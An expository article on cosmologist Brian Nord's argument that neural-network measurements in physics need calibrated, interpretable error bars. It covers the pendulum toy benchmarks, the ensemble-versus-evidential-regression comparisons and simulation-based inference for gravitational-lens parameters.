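# Brian Nord on uncertainty quantification as a requirement for trustworthy AI in physics

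## Why Nord says a measurement made with AI needs an interpretable error bar

Brian Nord is a cosmologist at the University of Chicago and Fermilab, the US particle-physics laboratory outside Chicago. His university profile lists his subjects as galaxy clusters, the cosmic microwave background and strong gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or clusters whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. He leads the Deep Skies Lab, which brings computer scientists and astronomers together to work on such problems.

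Nord turned to deep learning when he faced tens of thousands of images to scan by eye for lenses, as he recalls in Astrobites' *Meet the AAS Keynote Speakers*, an interview from January 2021. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. In July of that year, Fermilab (2021) described Nord's aim as a hybrid method that would combine the strengths of machine learning with the interpretations of statistics. The statistical interpretation is the harder part. Nord argues that physicists should not rely on a network to measure a physical quantity until they can interpret its error bar as they would any other.

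### What an error bar means

When a physicist writes that the acceleration of gravity is 9.8 ± 0.1 m/s², the error bar, ±0.1, is an estimate of how far off 9.8 may be. By the usual convention, it is one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, such ranges should contain the true value about 68 times in 100. If someone checks 100 of them against known answers and only 40 contain the true value, the error bars are too small, even if the central values are right on average.

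Calibration, which statisticians call coverage, means that stated frequencies match actual ones. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Quantification in AI for HEP*, a paper Nord co-wrote for high-energy physicists, Chen, Dey and colleagues (2022) give the standard example of intervals labelled 80%, which should contain the truth 80% of the time. Likewise, of the objects that a classifier gives a 0.8 probability of being a galaxy, 80% should be galaxies. They note that most common machine-learning algorithms are not calibrated, and that good calibration averaged over all inputs can hide failures on particular kinds of input.

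Physicists also want to know where an uncertainty comes from, and they sort it into two kinds. In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) take their definitions from the international guide to measurement, but warn that the community has no single standard. Statistical uncertainty is the spread an experimenter can calculate from repeated measurements under the same conditions, such as the scatter in ten timings of a pendulum. Systematic uncertainty is what the experimenter assesses by any other means. It may reflect doubt about the theory or a ruler's calibration, or come from a figure borrowed from another experiment. It is also expressed as a width, and Caldeira and Nord distinguish it from a known bias, which a careful experimenter corrects before quoting a result.

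Machine-learning researchers cut things differently. For them aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as detector noise or the blurring of a telescope image, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the model itself and should shrink as the training set grows. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the division as an identity. For a prediction *y* at input *x*, with model weights θ and training data *D*,

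$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big).$$

The first term, the aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter that would remain if someone knew the right weights exactly, averaged over all the weights that the training data leave plausible. The second, the epistemic uncertainty, is how much the central prediction moves as the weights range over those plausible values. If five networks all predict 9.8 for a pendulum, each with a predicted scatter of 0.3, nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each has almost no predicted scatter but their predictions run from 9.2 to 10.4, nearly all of it is epistemic.

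### Two vocabularies that do not quite match

Caldeira and Nord tried to explain how computer scientists' terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" relate to physicists' terms "statistical" and "systematic," because they are not exact synonyms, respectively. In their pendulum example, a simulated experimenter measures the period ten times but the length of the arm only once.

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
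| **Statistical** | Noise in the data that shows up as a spread of measurements (noise in the ten timings) | None |
| **Systematic** | Noise in the data that does not show up as a spread of measurements (noise in the single length) | Doubt about the model's fidelity (inputs far from the training set) |

The lower left cell is an exception to the simple translation. A single length has no spread, so the input doesn't show how noisy it is, and a network can only learn the typical noise from its training examples. Physicists call the resulting uncertainty systematic, while machine-learning researchers call it aleatoric. At an April 2021 colloquium at Harvard's Institute for Theory and Computation, Nord said the match between the two sets of terms was partial and the best that he and Caldeira could do.

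A year later, Chen and colleagues were more wary and called the correspondence "often ambiguous". They reasoned that epistemic uncertainty, as machine-learning papers define it, falls when the training set grows. But physicists often train networks on simulations, and they worry that the simulator has the physics wrong. Only new measurements of nature can help with that, because more examples from the same simulator would repeat its errors.

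The 2026 taxonomy by Haußmann and colleagues makes the trouble even clearer, because it has a similar table with the gap in a different place. It leaves the statistical-aleatoric cell empty and fills the statistical-epistemic cell, which Caldeira and Nord left blank. The two papers define "statistical" differently but don't really disagree about any fact. If a single timing of the pendulum scatters by 0.05 seconds, that scatter stays the same however many timings the experimenter takes. The uncertainty on the average keeps falling, and after ten timings it is 0.05/√10, or about 0.016 seconds. Caldeira and Nord define statistical uncertainty by how one finds it, so the noise in the timings counts as statistical and, because it is noise, as aleatoric. Haußmann and colleagues define it by whether it shrinks with more data. The part that shrinks is ignorance about a parameter, which they call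 epistemic. Either scheme works by itself, but a physicist who enters a network's "epistemic" figure under "systematic" in an error budget is following Caldeira and Nord's scheme and contradicting Haußmann's.

By 2025 Nord had largely given up on translating between the two vocabularies. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) state that the vocabularies are not interchangeable. One of their examples is the Bayesian neural network (BNN), a network whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. The spread of its predictions reflects uncertainty about those weights, though it may look like uncertainty about a physical quantity. Interpreting it that way requires an argument connecting the two.

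### The argument, step by step

In several talks and papers, most of them from 2020 to 2022, Nord argues against trusting neural networks with measurement. Taken together, his argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **A measurement is of little use without its uncertainty.** Chen and colleagues (2022) open with this, and Caldeira and Nord (2020) gave it as the reason physicists need confidence in a network's uncertainties before they adopt such tools widely. Two values for the expansion rate of the universe, 70 and 73 in the customary units, agree comfortably if each has an error bar of 2. They clash badly if each has an error bar of 0.5.

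2. **Physicists read that uncertainty in a definite sense, and later results depend on it.** At Harvard in April 2021 Nord described the ordinary practice: if you know the errors on the inputs to a physical system, you can propagate them through to the output. The question was whether deep learning could produce error bars that mean what physicists expect them to mean. Chen and colleagues (2022) add the consequence, that miscalibrated estimates bias whatever physical quantities someone later derives from them.

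3. **Deep-learning error estimates do not arrive in that sense.** Nord, in *Deeply Uncertain*, the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University in May 2021 (it shares its main title with the pendulum paper), wrote that physicists could not yet interpret them physically. When a network estimates a galaxy's properties from an image, its errors need not match those from a traditional likelihood fit. In the January 2021 interview with Astrobites, Nord made the complaint more simply: the errors do not come out as statistical and systematic uncertainty.

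4. **So physicists should not yet rely on deep learning for direct measurement.** The Rutgers abstract makes statistically robust error estimates a condition of using the tools confidently for that purpose.

Few physicists would dispute the first premise; Haußmann and colleagues call a result without reliable uncertainty scientifically incomplete. The second premise follows almost directly from arithmetic. A cosmologist who averages several measurements normally weights each by one over the square of its error bar. If a network reports half its true uncertainty, its result gets four times the weight it should, and the average's error bar is too small.

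The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which compares neural networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In MCMC, a computer samples possible parameter values, visiting each about as often as the data and prior knowledge favour it. The physicist must first write down a likelihood, a formula for how probable the data would be given each set of values, and everything in that formula has a meaning. At Harvard, Nord contrasted this with a network, whose weights, unlike a slope or an intercept, are mostly arbitrary and contain little physical intuition beyond what the training data bring in. He also complained that astronomers were publishing network error bars with little discussion of whether they "mean anything", and mostly showed that they could make them small. Caldeira and Nord had built the pendulum test in response, and found conditions in which all three methods they tried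 gave the wrong uncertainties.

"Need not match" is a modest claim, since it allows that networks sometimes get their errors right. An MCMC fit is also not a reliable benchmark if its likelihood is wrong. The premise has held up fairly well for off-the-shelf networks. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, a 2025 white paper, still reports that off-the-shelf deep-learning models often give overconfident predictions. Fermilab's undated project page, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI*, says that current methods also struggle, particularly with noisy data or complex problems.

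The "not yet" of 2021 is now dated as a statement about every method. In *Analysis, Design, and Operations in Science Experiments*, a set of seminar slides, Nord (2025) calls simulation-based inference (SBI) "well-tested" in data analysis. SBI trains a network on simulations to estimate physical parameters, so nobody has to write down the likelihood formula. The slides also list unsolved problems, including prediction outside the range of the training data. So by 2025 the more specific question was which checks a method had passed.

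There is also a gap between the second premise and the third, because a network might give perfectly calibrated intervals without dividing them into statistical and systematic parts. That might be enough for a single object, but it isn't enough for an average over many. Suppose a network measures the masses of 10,000 lenses, each to within 10%. If the errors are independent, the average mass is good to 0.1%. If a flaw in the simulations gives all 10,000 estimates the same 2% error, the average is good to only about 2%, and more lenses will not improve it. The individual error bars look almost the same in both cases. Trivedi and Nord make a related point about conformal prediction, a technique that uses examples with known answers to set intervals that cover the truth at a chosen rate. Even when the coverage is valid, the interval combines all the sources of error, so nobody can tell from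 it which part more data would reduce. This is a good reason to ask for error bars that are interpretable as well as calibrated.

### Finding things and measuring them

Nord applies the argument to only some uses of networks in astronomy. He told the Harvard audience that if everyone stopped developing new algorithms, the existing ones would be enough for finding more objects of kinds that astronomers already know ("we're good"), but that measuring things from images was "a really sticky wicket".

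The demand for automatic finders is real enough. Nord's 2025 slides put the number of known lenses in which one galaxy magnifies another at about 1,000, and the number that the Rubin Observatory's ten-year sky survey should find at 120,000. People have mostly found lenses by looking at pictures, which will not scale to that. In the Astrobites interview Nord said that the main worry for such work is bias between the training sample and the test sample: a network that has learned from simulated lenses may miss real ones that look different. He considered this unsolved, but not hopeless. One tool is domain adaptation, a way of training that makes a network treat labelled simulations and unlabelled real data alike. At Harvard he reported that it had raised accuracy by about 20% when colleagues trained a detector of merging galaxies on simulations and applied it to real survey images. (He left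 it to the audience to judge whether gains like that were worth a couple of years of work.)

An error bar matters less for finding gravitational lenses than for measuring a galaxy's mass, because an astronomer can check a candidate lens with a better telescope but can't look up the galaxy's true mass.

Chen and colleagues draw a second distinction, independent of the first. When a network's output goes directly into the statistical model that physicists compare with data, its errors become errors in the result. In other cases, the network's quality affects only how efficient the analysis is. For example, if a particle physicist uses a network only to sort collision events and establishes separately how the sorting behaves, a poor network would widen the final error bar but would not make the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues add that even these cases need some thought about which uncertainties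 to include. They want all of them included when a network controls an instrument, because a bad decision can damage the equipment.

Finding lenses is hard to separate from measuring them once the found objects go into a catalogue and the catalogue goes into an analysis. According to Nord's slides, cosmologists use the delay between a lens's different light paths to estimate the expansion rate, and the distribution of mass in a galaxy or cluster to learn about dark matter. If a finder picked out bright, wide arcs more readily than faint, narrow ones, the average mass in the catalogue would be too high, because wide arcs tend to come from massive lenses. This would be true even if every mass were measured perfectly.

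Chen and colleagues describe a case of this sort from particle physics. To estimate how much background lies under a possible signal, physicists often fit a smoothly falling curve to the background events. A classifier that throws out uninteresting events makes the search more sensitive and shrinks the statistical uncertainty, but it can also change the shape of the remaining background so that a smooth curve no longer fits. The final result may then have a large bias, even though the classifier made no measurement itself. Physicists can train the classifier to ignore the quantity they are fitting, which makes it a weaker classifier but can lower the total uncertainty.

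This situation is fairly common. Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues (2026) report in *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* that the collaboration already uses machine learning throughout its work, including to classify transients, which are objects such as supernovae that brighten and fade. Cosmologists use one type of supernova to measure distances, so misclassifying a supernova can produce a wrong distance.

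The distinction therefore holds for a list of candidates that people will check one by one, but it is much weaker for a catalogue that nobody will check. For such a catalogue, someone has to know which objects the finder misses and how often, and the finder's class probabilities have to be calibrated. These requirements are a bit different from an error bar on each object. Nord's worry about sample bias covers part of them, but "we're good" is too generous for an unchecked catalogue.

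### Other grounds for trust

Some researchers in the field start from requirements other than the error bar. Ntampaka (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning for Astrophysical Discovery*, the abstract of a November colloquium at the Space Telescope Science Institute, names interpretability and domain adaptation as the keystones of trustworthy models. Ho (2026), in *WI Brown Bag Seminar with Matthew Ho*, asks for robustness and interpretability before cosmologists adopt machine learning. Aubourg and colleagues are closer to Nord. They say the value of these tools in precision cosmology depends on trustworthy uncertainty quantification, robustness to shifted data and wrong models, and reproducible pipelines.

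"Interpretable" has two meanings in this discussion. Nord's premise is about an interpretable error bar, one that a physicist can read as a frequency and trace to its sources. More commonly, a model is called interpretable if a person can follow its workings well enough to see why it gave a particular answer. Neither kind of interpretability guarantees the other. A network could use exactly the right feature of a galaxy cluster and still report half its true uncertainty. Another could be well calibrated on simulations because it relies on a quirk of the simulator, and then fail on real observations. Ntampaka's two keystones would be likely to catch only the second failure.

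These views differ mainly in emphasis. At Harvard, Nord said the field was past the point where a paper could simply show that a network works. He wanted authors to examine what the network responds to and how its answers change when the data change, and he mentioned that he was drafting a document on standards for such papers with Ntampaka and Josh Peek. In their 2025 paper, Nord and Trivedi go further. They require an uncertainty estimate to have a theoretical guarantee, evidence that the guarantee holds in practice, and "model correspondence", meaning that the estimate respects what physicists know about the system, such as its symmetries and conservation laws. On their account, an error bar that meets the first two requirements could still be scientifically meaningless.

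Nord also sees a social side to trust. At Harvard, Nord said the worry was how people, alone and in groups, decide to use AI tools, not "robot overlords." Syracuse University's *Deeply Uncertain* (2021), a notice for a talk that February, ties this concern to error bars: without proper ways of managing uncertainty and bias, AI could compromise science and disenfranchise citizens. Nord told Astrobites that people should ask how others will use any technology this disruptive to concentrate power.

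Better error bars would not settle such questions. When the astronomer Rebecca Nevin suggested at the Harvard talk that interpretability does not automatically make a system ethical, Nord agreed completely. He said his technical job was to make algorithms as interpretable as possible, so that when regulation comes, scientists can say what they know about a model and how people ought to use it. He left it to society to decide whether to use a model at all, and noted that at least 13 cities had already barred their own agencies from using facial recognition.

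## Tests on toy problems where the true uncertainty is known

Nobody can check the error bar a network puts on a galaxy's mass, because nobody knows the true mass or the error bar that a perfect analysis would give. A toy problem is simple enough for a physicist to calculate both. In his Harvard ITC talk, Nord said that the systems in astronomy papers were "way too complicated" for this kind of check. So he and João Caldeira simulated a pendulum, where they could add the errors themselves and know nearly everything about the system.

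Ready-made data sets rarely allow tests against a known uncertainty. Voetberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepBench* that standard image collections are of little help in studying uncertainty. Large physics simulations are better, since a researcher can trace an output back to the settings that produced it, but there are relatively few of them. *DeepBench* describes the group's software for simulating simple objects such as pendulums and elliptical galaxies.

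### The pendulum and its correct error bar

Caldeira and Nord gave their networks an undergraduate laboratory exercise, which is to work out the acceleration of gravity, *g*, from a pendulum's length *L* and its period *T*:

$$g = 4\pi^2\,\frac{L}{T^2}.$$

Each simulated pendulum came with 13 numbers: its mass, the largest angle of its swing, one measurement of *L* and ten of *T*. The mass and the angle do not enter the formula, but a student would write them down too. The length measurements all had 2% noise, while the noise in the period measurements varied from one pendulum to the next.

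The correct error bar follows from ordinary error propagation. A small percentage error in *L* produces the same percentage error in *g*. An error in *T* counts double, because the formula squares *T*. Independent errors add as squares, so

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_g}{g}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma_L}{L}\right)^2 + \left(2\,\frac{\sigma_{\bar T}}{\bar T}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar T$ is the average of the ten readings. Suppose each reading has 5% noise. The average is then good to 5/√10, or 1.58%, which doubles to 3.16%. With the 2% from the length, the total is √(3.16² + 2²), or about 3.7%. For a true value of 9.8 m/s² the error bar should be about 0.37. The same sum gives 2.1% when the readings have 1% noise, 6.6% when they have 10% and 12.8% when they have 20%.

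Caldeira and Nord trained their networks on 90,000 such pendulums, with *g* between 5 and 15 m/s² and *L* between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. They then compared the networks' error bars with the calculated ones.

### How the networks produce error bars

They tested three methods: deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and concrete dropout. In all three the network has two outputs, a best estimate μ and a width σ, and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small on average:

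$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(g-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalizes choosing a huge σ just to be safe, and the second becomes large if μ misses the true *g* by much more than σ. If the estimates for some kind of pendulum typically miss by 0.3, the best σ for that kind is 0.3. The network can therefore learn an error bar from examples labeled only with the true *g*. This σ is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

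A single network's prediction doesn't show whether an equally good network would have given a different answer. To estimate this epistemic part of the uncertainty, Caldeira and Nord collected ten predictions for each pendulum. The methods differ in how they produce those predictions.

In a **deep ensemble**, the researcher trains the same network ten times from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions should be similar where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Caldeira and Nord also tried training each copy on a different random resample of the data, which did not help.

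**Bayesian neural networks.** Each weight is a probability distribution, and the researcher draws ten sets of weights from the trained network. Bayes' theorem says in principle what the distributions should be, but nobody can compute them exactly for a network. Training instead looks for an approximate distribution *q(w)* over the weights *w* that minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

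The first term is small when the weights fit the training data *D*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much *q(w)* differs from the prior *p(w)*, the distribution assumed before training. The method's main weakness is that *q(w)* is an approximation. The 2025 review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* still describes reliable distributions over millions of weights as computationally prohibitive.

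Concrete dropout is a version of dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on each pass through the network. Researchers introduced dropout to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely, and originally used it only in training. If they leave it on when the network makes predictions, each pass uses a slightly different set of neurons, so ten passes give ten predictions. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes this as an implicit collection of networks. In the concrete version, training also sets the fraction of neurons to drop in each layer.

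After that the arithmetic is the same for every method. With *N* = 10 predictions,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{al}}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2, \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{ep}}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i^2 - \hat g^2, \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{pr}}^2 = \sigma_{\mathrm{al}}^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{ep}}^2.$$

Here σ_al² and σ_ep² estimate the two terms of the variance identity given earlier, and σ_pr is the total error bar. If the ten widths are all 0.37 and the estimates scatter by 0.10, the total is 0.38, so modest disagreement between the networks adds little to the total error bar.

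### Error bars that do not vary

Caldeira and Nord trained the networks with three ranges of noise in the period readings. The left half of the table below gives the correlation between the networks' aleatoric error bars and the calculated ones, where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means no relation. The right half gives miscalibration, the average gap between stated and actual coverage, for pendulums inside and outside the range of lengths used in training. For example, 0.21 is a gap of 21 percentage points. All figures are averages over six runs.

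| | Correlation, 1–5% noise | 1–10% | 1–20% | Miscalibration, *L* = 0.2–0.8 m (trained) | 0.8–1.2 m | 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |

With 1–5% noise, all three methods failed, giving every pendulum nearly the same percentage error bar however much its ten readings scattered. Ensembles and dropout worked when the range widened to 10%, but the Bayesian network didn't work until it widened to 20%.

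Caldeira and Nord explain that a network early in training tends to give the average answer for every input, and learns to tell inputs apart only if the training set varies enough. Researchers already knew this about predictions, and the pendulum test showed that it also applies to error bars. Nord said at Harvard that a network has to be trained on a wide variety of both values and uncertainties.

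The failure is easy to miss because a constant error bar can be right on average. Suppose half the pendulums have 1% noise in their readings and half have 5%, so that the correct error bars are 2.1% and 3.7%. If a network always gives an error bar of 3%, its ranges will contain the true value for about 85% of the less noisy pendulums and 58% of the noisier ones. The average over the whole set is 71%, close to the correct 68%. A standard calibration plot pools all the pendulums, so it would show almost nothing wrong.

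They advise checking whether the aleatoric error bars vary from one input to the next, which doesn't require knowing the true uncertainty. If they don't vary, the researcher should add noisier examples to the training set, by taking new data or adding artificial noise to copies of the existing data. The check would catch a network that gives every input the same error bar, but not one whose error bars vary in the wrong way. The 2% noise in the length caused no trouble, but only because it was the same in training and testing.

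Even with the widest range of noise, the error bars were too large for the low-noise pendulums and too small for the high-noise ones. Caldeira and Nord attribute this to an uneven spread of uncertainties in the training set. Even a perfect method would probably show some of this mismatch, because ten readings determine the size of the noise only to within about 24%. A sensible estimate therefore leans towards the noise levels that were common in training, while the calculated error bar uses only the readings.

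### Outside the training range

Epistemic uncertainty should grow when a network is given inputs unlike its training data. Caldeira and Nord first tested this with longer pendulums, adjusting the periods so that *g* stayed between 5 and 15. Concrete dropout did badly, estimating zero epistemic uncertainty for most inputs. Training had pushed its dropout probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and the network had only 300 hidden neurons, so about 97 passes in 100 would drop none of them. As a result, the ten predictions were nearly always identical.

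All the methods gave error bars that were too small for the longest pendulums, as Caldeira and Nord conclude, but by very different amounts. The deep ensemble's calibration gap there was 3.5 percentage points, the same as the Bayesian network's inside its training range. Both methods were slightly better calibrated just outside the training range than inside it, perhaps because their error bars inside it were a little too wide.

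The networks failed more seriously when *g* itself went above 15. Their estimates stayed near 15, although nothing in their design prevented higher values. For a pendulum where *g* is 20, they would estimate about 15, an error of about 5. The epistemic uncertainty of the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose, but far too slowly to cover errors of that size. The scatter between networks measures only how much they disagree, and ten networks with the same design and training data can all be wrong in the same direction.

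Caldeira and Nord therefore suggest that ensembles and Bayesian networks might flag unfamiliar inputs, but that nobody should rely on the size of the epistemic error bar for those inputs. Overall, they recommend deep ensembles, which were the best or close to the best in every test and are the easiest to understand, since they only involve training a network several times. They don't claim that this ranking holds for every problem.

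### Ensembles against evidential regression

*DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from noise in the data. Physicists often know this part exactly in advance because they understand the process that produces the noise, such as the random arrival of photons at a detector. The paper compares deep ensembles with deep evidential regression, which needs only one network.

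An evidential network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. The best estimate of the answer *y* is γ. The other three describe a range of bell curves that the answer might have come from, each with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta).$$

Here Γ⁻¹ is the inverse-gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. Roughly speaking, ν and α count the evidence: a large ν pins down the mean and a large α pins down the variance. Averaging over all these bell curves gives a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its width is the aleatoric uncertainty,

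$$\sigma_{\mathrm{al}} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\alpha\nu}}.$$

Training favours t-distributions that make the right answers probable. It also adds a penalty proportional to the prediction error divided by the t-distribution's width, multiplied by the total evidence 2ν + α, so the penalty for an error is larger when the network's outputs imply more evidence.

The simpler of the two data sets consisted of points on straight lines, *y = mx*, and the network had to predict *y* from *m* and *x*. The other consisted of simulated galaxy images, 32 pixels on a side, and the network had to predict the sum of the pixel values. Noise was added either to the answers (output noise) or to *x* and the pixels (input noise), in amounts chosen to produce an error of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 in the answer. The images needed very little noise per pixel, because independent errors on 1,024 pixels combine to √1024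 = 32 times the error on one, so about 0.003 per pixel produces an error of 0.1 in the sum.

In all 12 experiments for each method, the predicted uncertainty rose with the true noise. An experiment counted as well calibrated if the average predicted uncertainty was within one standard deviation of the true value, where the standard deviation is that of the predicted uncertainties. Seven of the ensemble experiments met this criterion, but only two of the evidential ones did. On the number tables, ensembles were well calibrated at medium and high noise but slightly overestimated the uncertainty at low noise. The evidential networks mostly overestimated the uncertainty at low noise and underestimated it at medium and high noise. Both methods did worst on images with the most pixel noise.

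### Problems with the scoring

The calibration test favours methods whose predictions scatter more. Suppose the true uncertainty is 0.1. A network that always predicts between 0.094 and 0.096 fails, though it is only 5% too low. A network whose predictions average 0.07 and scatter by 0.04 passes, though many of them are less than half the true value. The noise was the same for every example within each experiment, so any scatter in the predictions is error. Averaging over ten networks probably reduces an ensemble's scatter, which would make the test harder for ensembles, so their lead may well be real, but the counts of seven and two aren't enough to tell. The lab's code repository, deepskies' *DeepUQ neurIPS ML4PS Paper 2024*, contains notebooks that retrain all the models, so it would be fairly easy to rescore them by the percentage gap between predicted and true uncertainty.

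Constant noise also means that *DeepUQ* could not have detected the main failure in the pendulum study, because a network that predicted the same error bar for every input would score perfectly. The finding that predicted uncertainty rises with true noise is weaker than it sounds, because it compares separate networks, each trained at a single noise level. Each network only had to learn the average noise in its own training set, which even the failed pendulum networks did.

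For the noisiest images, the "true" uncertainty is doubtful. The value of 0.1 is the error someone would make by adding up the noisy pixels. But a galaxy has a regular shape, and a network that has learned the shape can discount pixels that contain mostly noise. The networks seem to have done this, since Nevin and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.0047 for the ensemble and 0.0042 for the evidential network in this experiment, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.07 and 0.065. An error bar of 0.07 would have matched the ensemble's typical error but fallen short of the target of 0.1. At least part of the worst result in the paper may therefore come from the benchmark.

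Training set size also confounds the comparison between tables and images. The tabular training set had 90,000 points and the image training set had only 4,500 images, which might explain some of the poorer performance on images.

Nevin and colleagues limit their conclusions to toy data with constant Gaussian noise, and say that their results do not show an inherent flaw in either method. They suggest more research on recalibration (correcting a network's error bars after training), particularly for noisy images. Bramlage, Karg and Curio had already proposed recalibration in 2023, in work on estimating human poses, after finding that an evidential network was well calibrated on simple data but overconfident on images.

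### Later work

The December 2025 review *Machine Learning* is more favorable to evidential regression. It reports that the method can be about as well calibrated in practice as repulsive ensembles, which are deep ensembles trained with a penalty that pushes the members to differ. However, the review discusses uncertainty about the model, while *DeepUQ* scored only estimates of the noise in the data, so both findings could be right. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), from Fermilab, extends the comparison of methods beyond toy problems to AION-1, an astronomical foundation model, which is a large general-purpose network that researchers adapt to particular tasks.

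In a 2025 paper that contains no new experiment, Trivedi and Nord object that physicists often report the variance of a deep ensemble as its uncertainty without showing that it has the right coverage or behaves like a posterior, the distribution that Bayes' theorem would give. They write that "a standard deviation over predictions is not epistemic uncertainty". In 2020 Caldeira and Nord had used that standard deviation as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty and had recommended ensembles. The 2020 results for *g* above 15 support the 2025 objection, because the networks' predictions agreed far more closely than their errors justified.

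Trivedi and Nord also want researchers to test error bars on data unlike the training set, repeat the training from different random starts, and put deliberate flaws into the simulator to see how the error bars respond. The pendulum study had tested unfamiliar data and repeated its runs six times. *DeepUQ* tested its networks only on data like their training data.

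## Estimating physical parameters from simulated telescope data

The pendulum networks estimated one unknown, and a student could work out the right error bar by hand. The group's next studies estimated up to 12 unknowns each, mostly from simulated images of gravitational lenses. When the two galaxies in a lens system line up almost exactly, the farther one appears stretched into arcs or a ring. The ring's angular radius, called the Einstein radius, is often about an arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree). It depends on the mass of the nearer galaxy and the distances to both.

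Astronomers traditionally measure such quantities by fitting each lens separately with MCMC, which has worked for samples of about 100 or fewer. In *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys*, Poh, Samudre and colleagues (2025) estimate that doing this for the Rubin Observatory's sky survey, LSST, would take about 1,000 person-years. They assume 100,000 lenses (a little below the 120,000 on Nord's 2025 slides), so each lens would take roughly 20 working hours. Computation takes only about an hour per lens, so most of the effort is human work.

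### How simulation-based inference works

Nord has planned to build on simulation-based inference (SBI) since at least July 2021, when Fermilab announced his Early Career Research Award from the US Department of Energy, worth $2.5 million over five years. Fermilab described SBI as "a sophisticated form of guess-and-check". Nord's team would first compare algorithms on simulated data, then measure features such as brightness and mass, and eventually produce new measurements of cosmic acceleration from real surveys.

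The older form of SBI, approximate Bayesian computation, really is guess-and-check. A computer guesses parameter values, simulates an image from them and keeps the guess if the image is close enough to the real one. The surviving guesses approximate the posterior. If "close enough" is strict, almost nothing survives, and the whole search has to start again for every new image. The neural version works like this:

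1. Draw a set of parameter values θ from the prior, the range of values considered plausible beforehand.
2. Run the simulator with those values to make an image *X*, including noise.
3. Repeat this *N* times, often several hundred thousand, and train a network to return a probability distribution *q*(θ | *X*) for each image.
4. Give the trained network a new image and read off its posterior.

Training in step 3 adjusts the network's weights φ to maximise

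$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\phi(\theta_i \mid X_i).$$

The score is high when the network gives high probability to the values that produced each image. If many values produce nearly the same image, the network scores best by spreading its probability over them in the right proportions. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the best possible *q* is the true posterior, but only for that simulator and prior.

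This is neural posterior estimation (NPE). Poh and colleagues represent *q* with a normalizing flow, which starts from a simple bell curve and reshapes it through reversible steps, so the result can be lopsided or have several peaks. Another network first compresses the image's 1,024 pixels into four numbers per parameter.

Neural ratio estimation (NRE) uses a classifier instead. Half its training examples pair an image with the parameter value that produced it, and half pair an image with a random value. If the classifier gives probability *d* that a pair is genuine, then

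$$\frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{p(X\mid\theta)}{p(X)},$$

and multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. For example, *d* = 0.8 means that the image is four times as probable with this value as it is on average over the prior. (A third variant, neural likelihood estimation, learns *p*(*X* | θ) itself.) NPE gives a posterior directly, while NRE makes it easy to combine many objects that share a parameter.

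All of these methods take a long time to train but analyse data quickly afterwards. Khullar, Nord and colleagues (2022), in *DIGS*, used NPE on simulated galaxy spectra and estimated that they could train the network and analyse about 100,000 spectra in the time one MCMC fit takes. The network's error bars were too wide for three of the five parameters.

### NPE against Bayesian neural networks

Poh and colleagues trained an NPE network and a Bayesian neural network (BNN) on the same simulated images, made to resemble those from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), which used a telescope in Chile. They varied one parameter, then five, then 12, and tested each network on 1,000 new images. Because they had chosen the true values, they could count how often the networks' intervals contained those values. The table gives the average error in the Einstein radius, with the range that covers 68% of the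 lenses.

| Parameters | Training images | NPE error (arcsec) | BNN error (arcsec) | NPE calibration | BNN calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | −0.0004 ± 0.0011 | 0.004 (+0.015, −0.012) | Within 5 points | Error bar much too wide |
| 5 | 400,000 | 0.002 (+0.013, −0.011) | 0.002 (+0.040, −0.035) | Good | Too wide for all five |
| 12 | 800,000 | −0.046 (+0.13, −0.078) | 0.14 (+0.17, −0.13) | Within 10 points for all | Rarely within 20 points |

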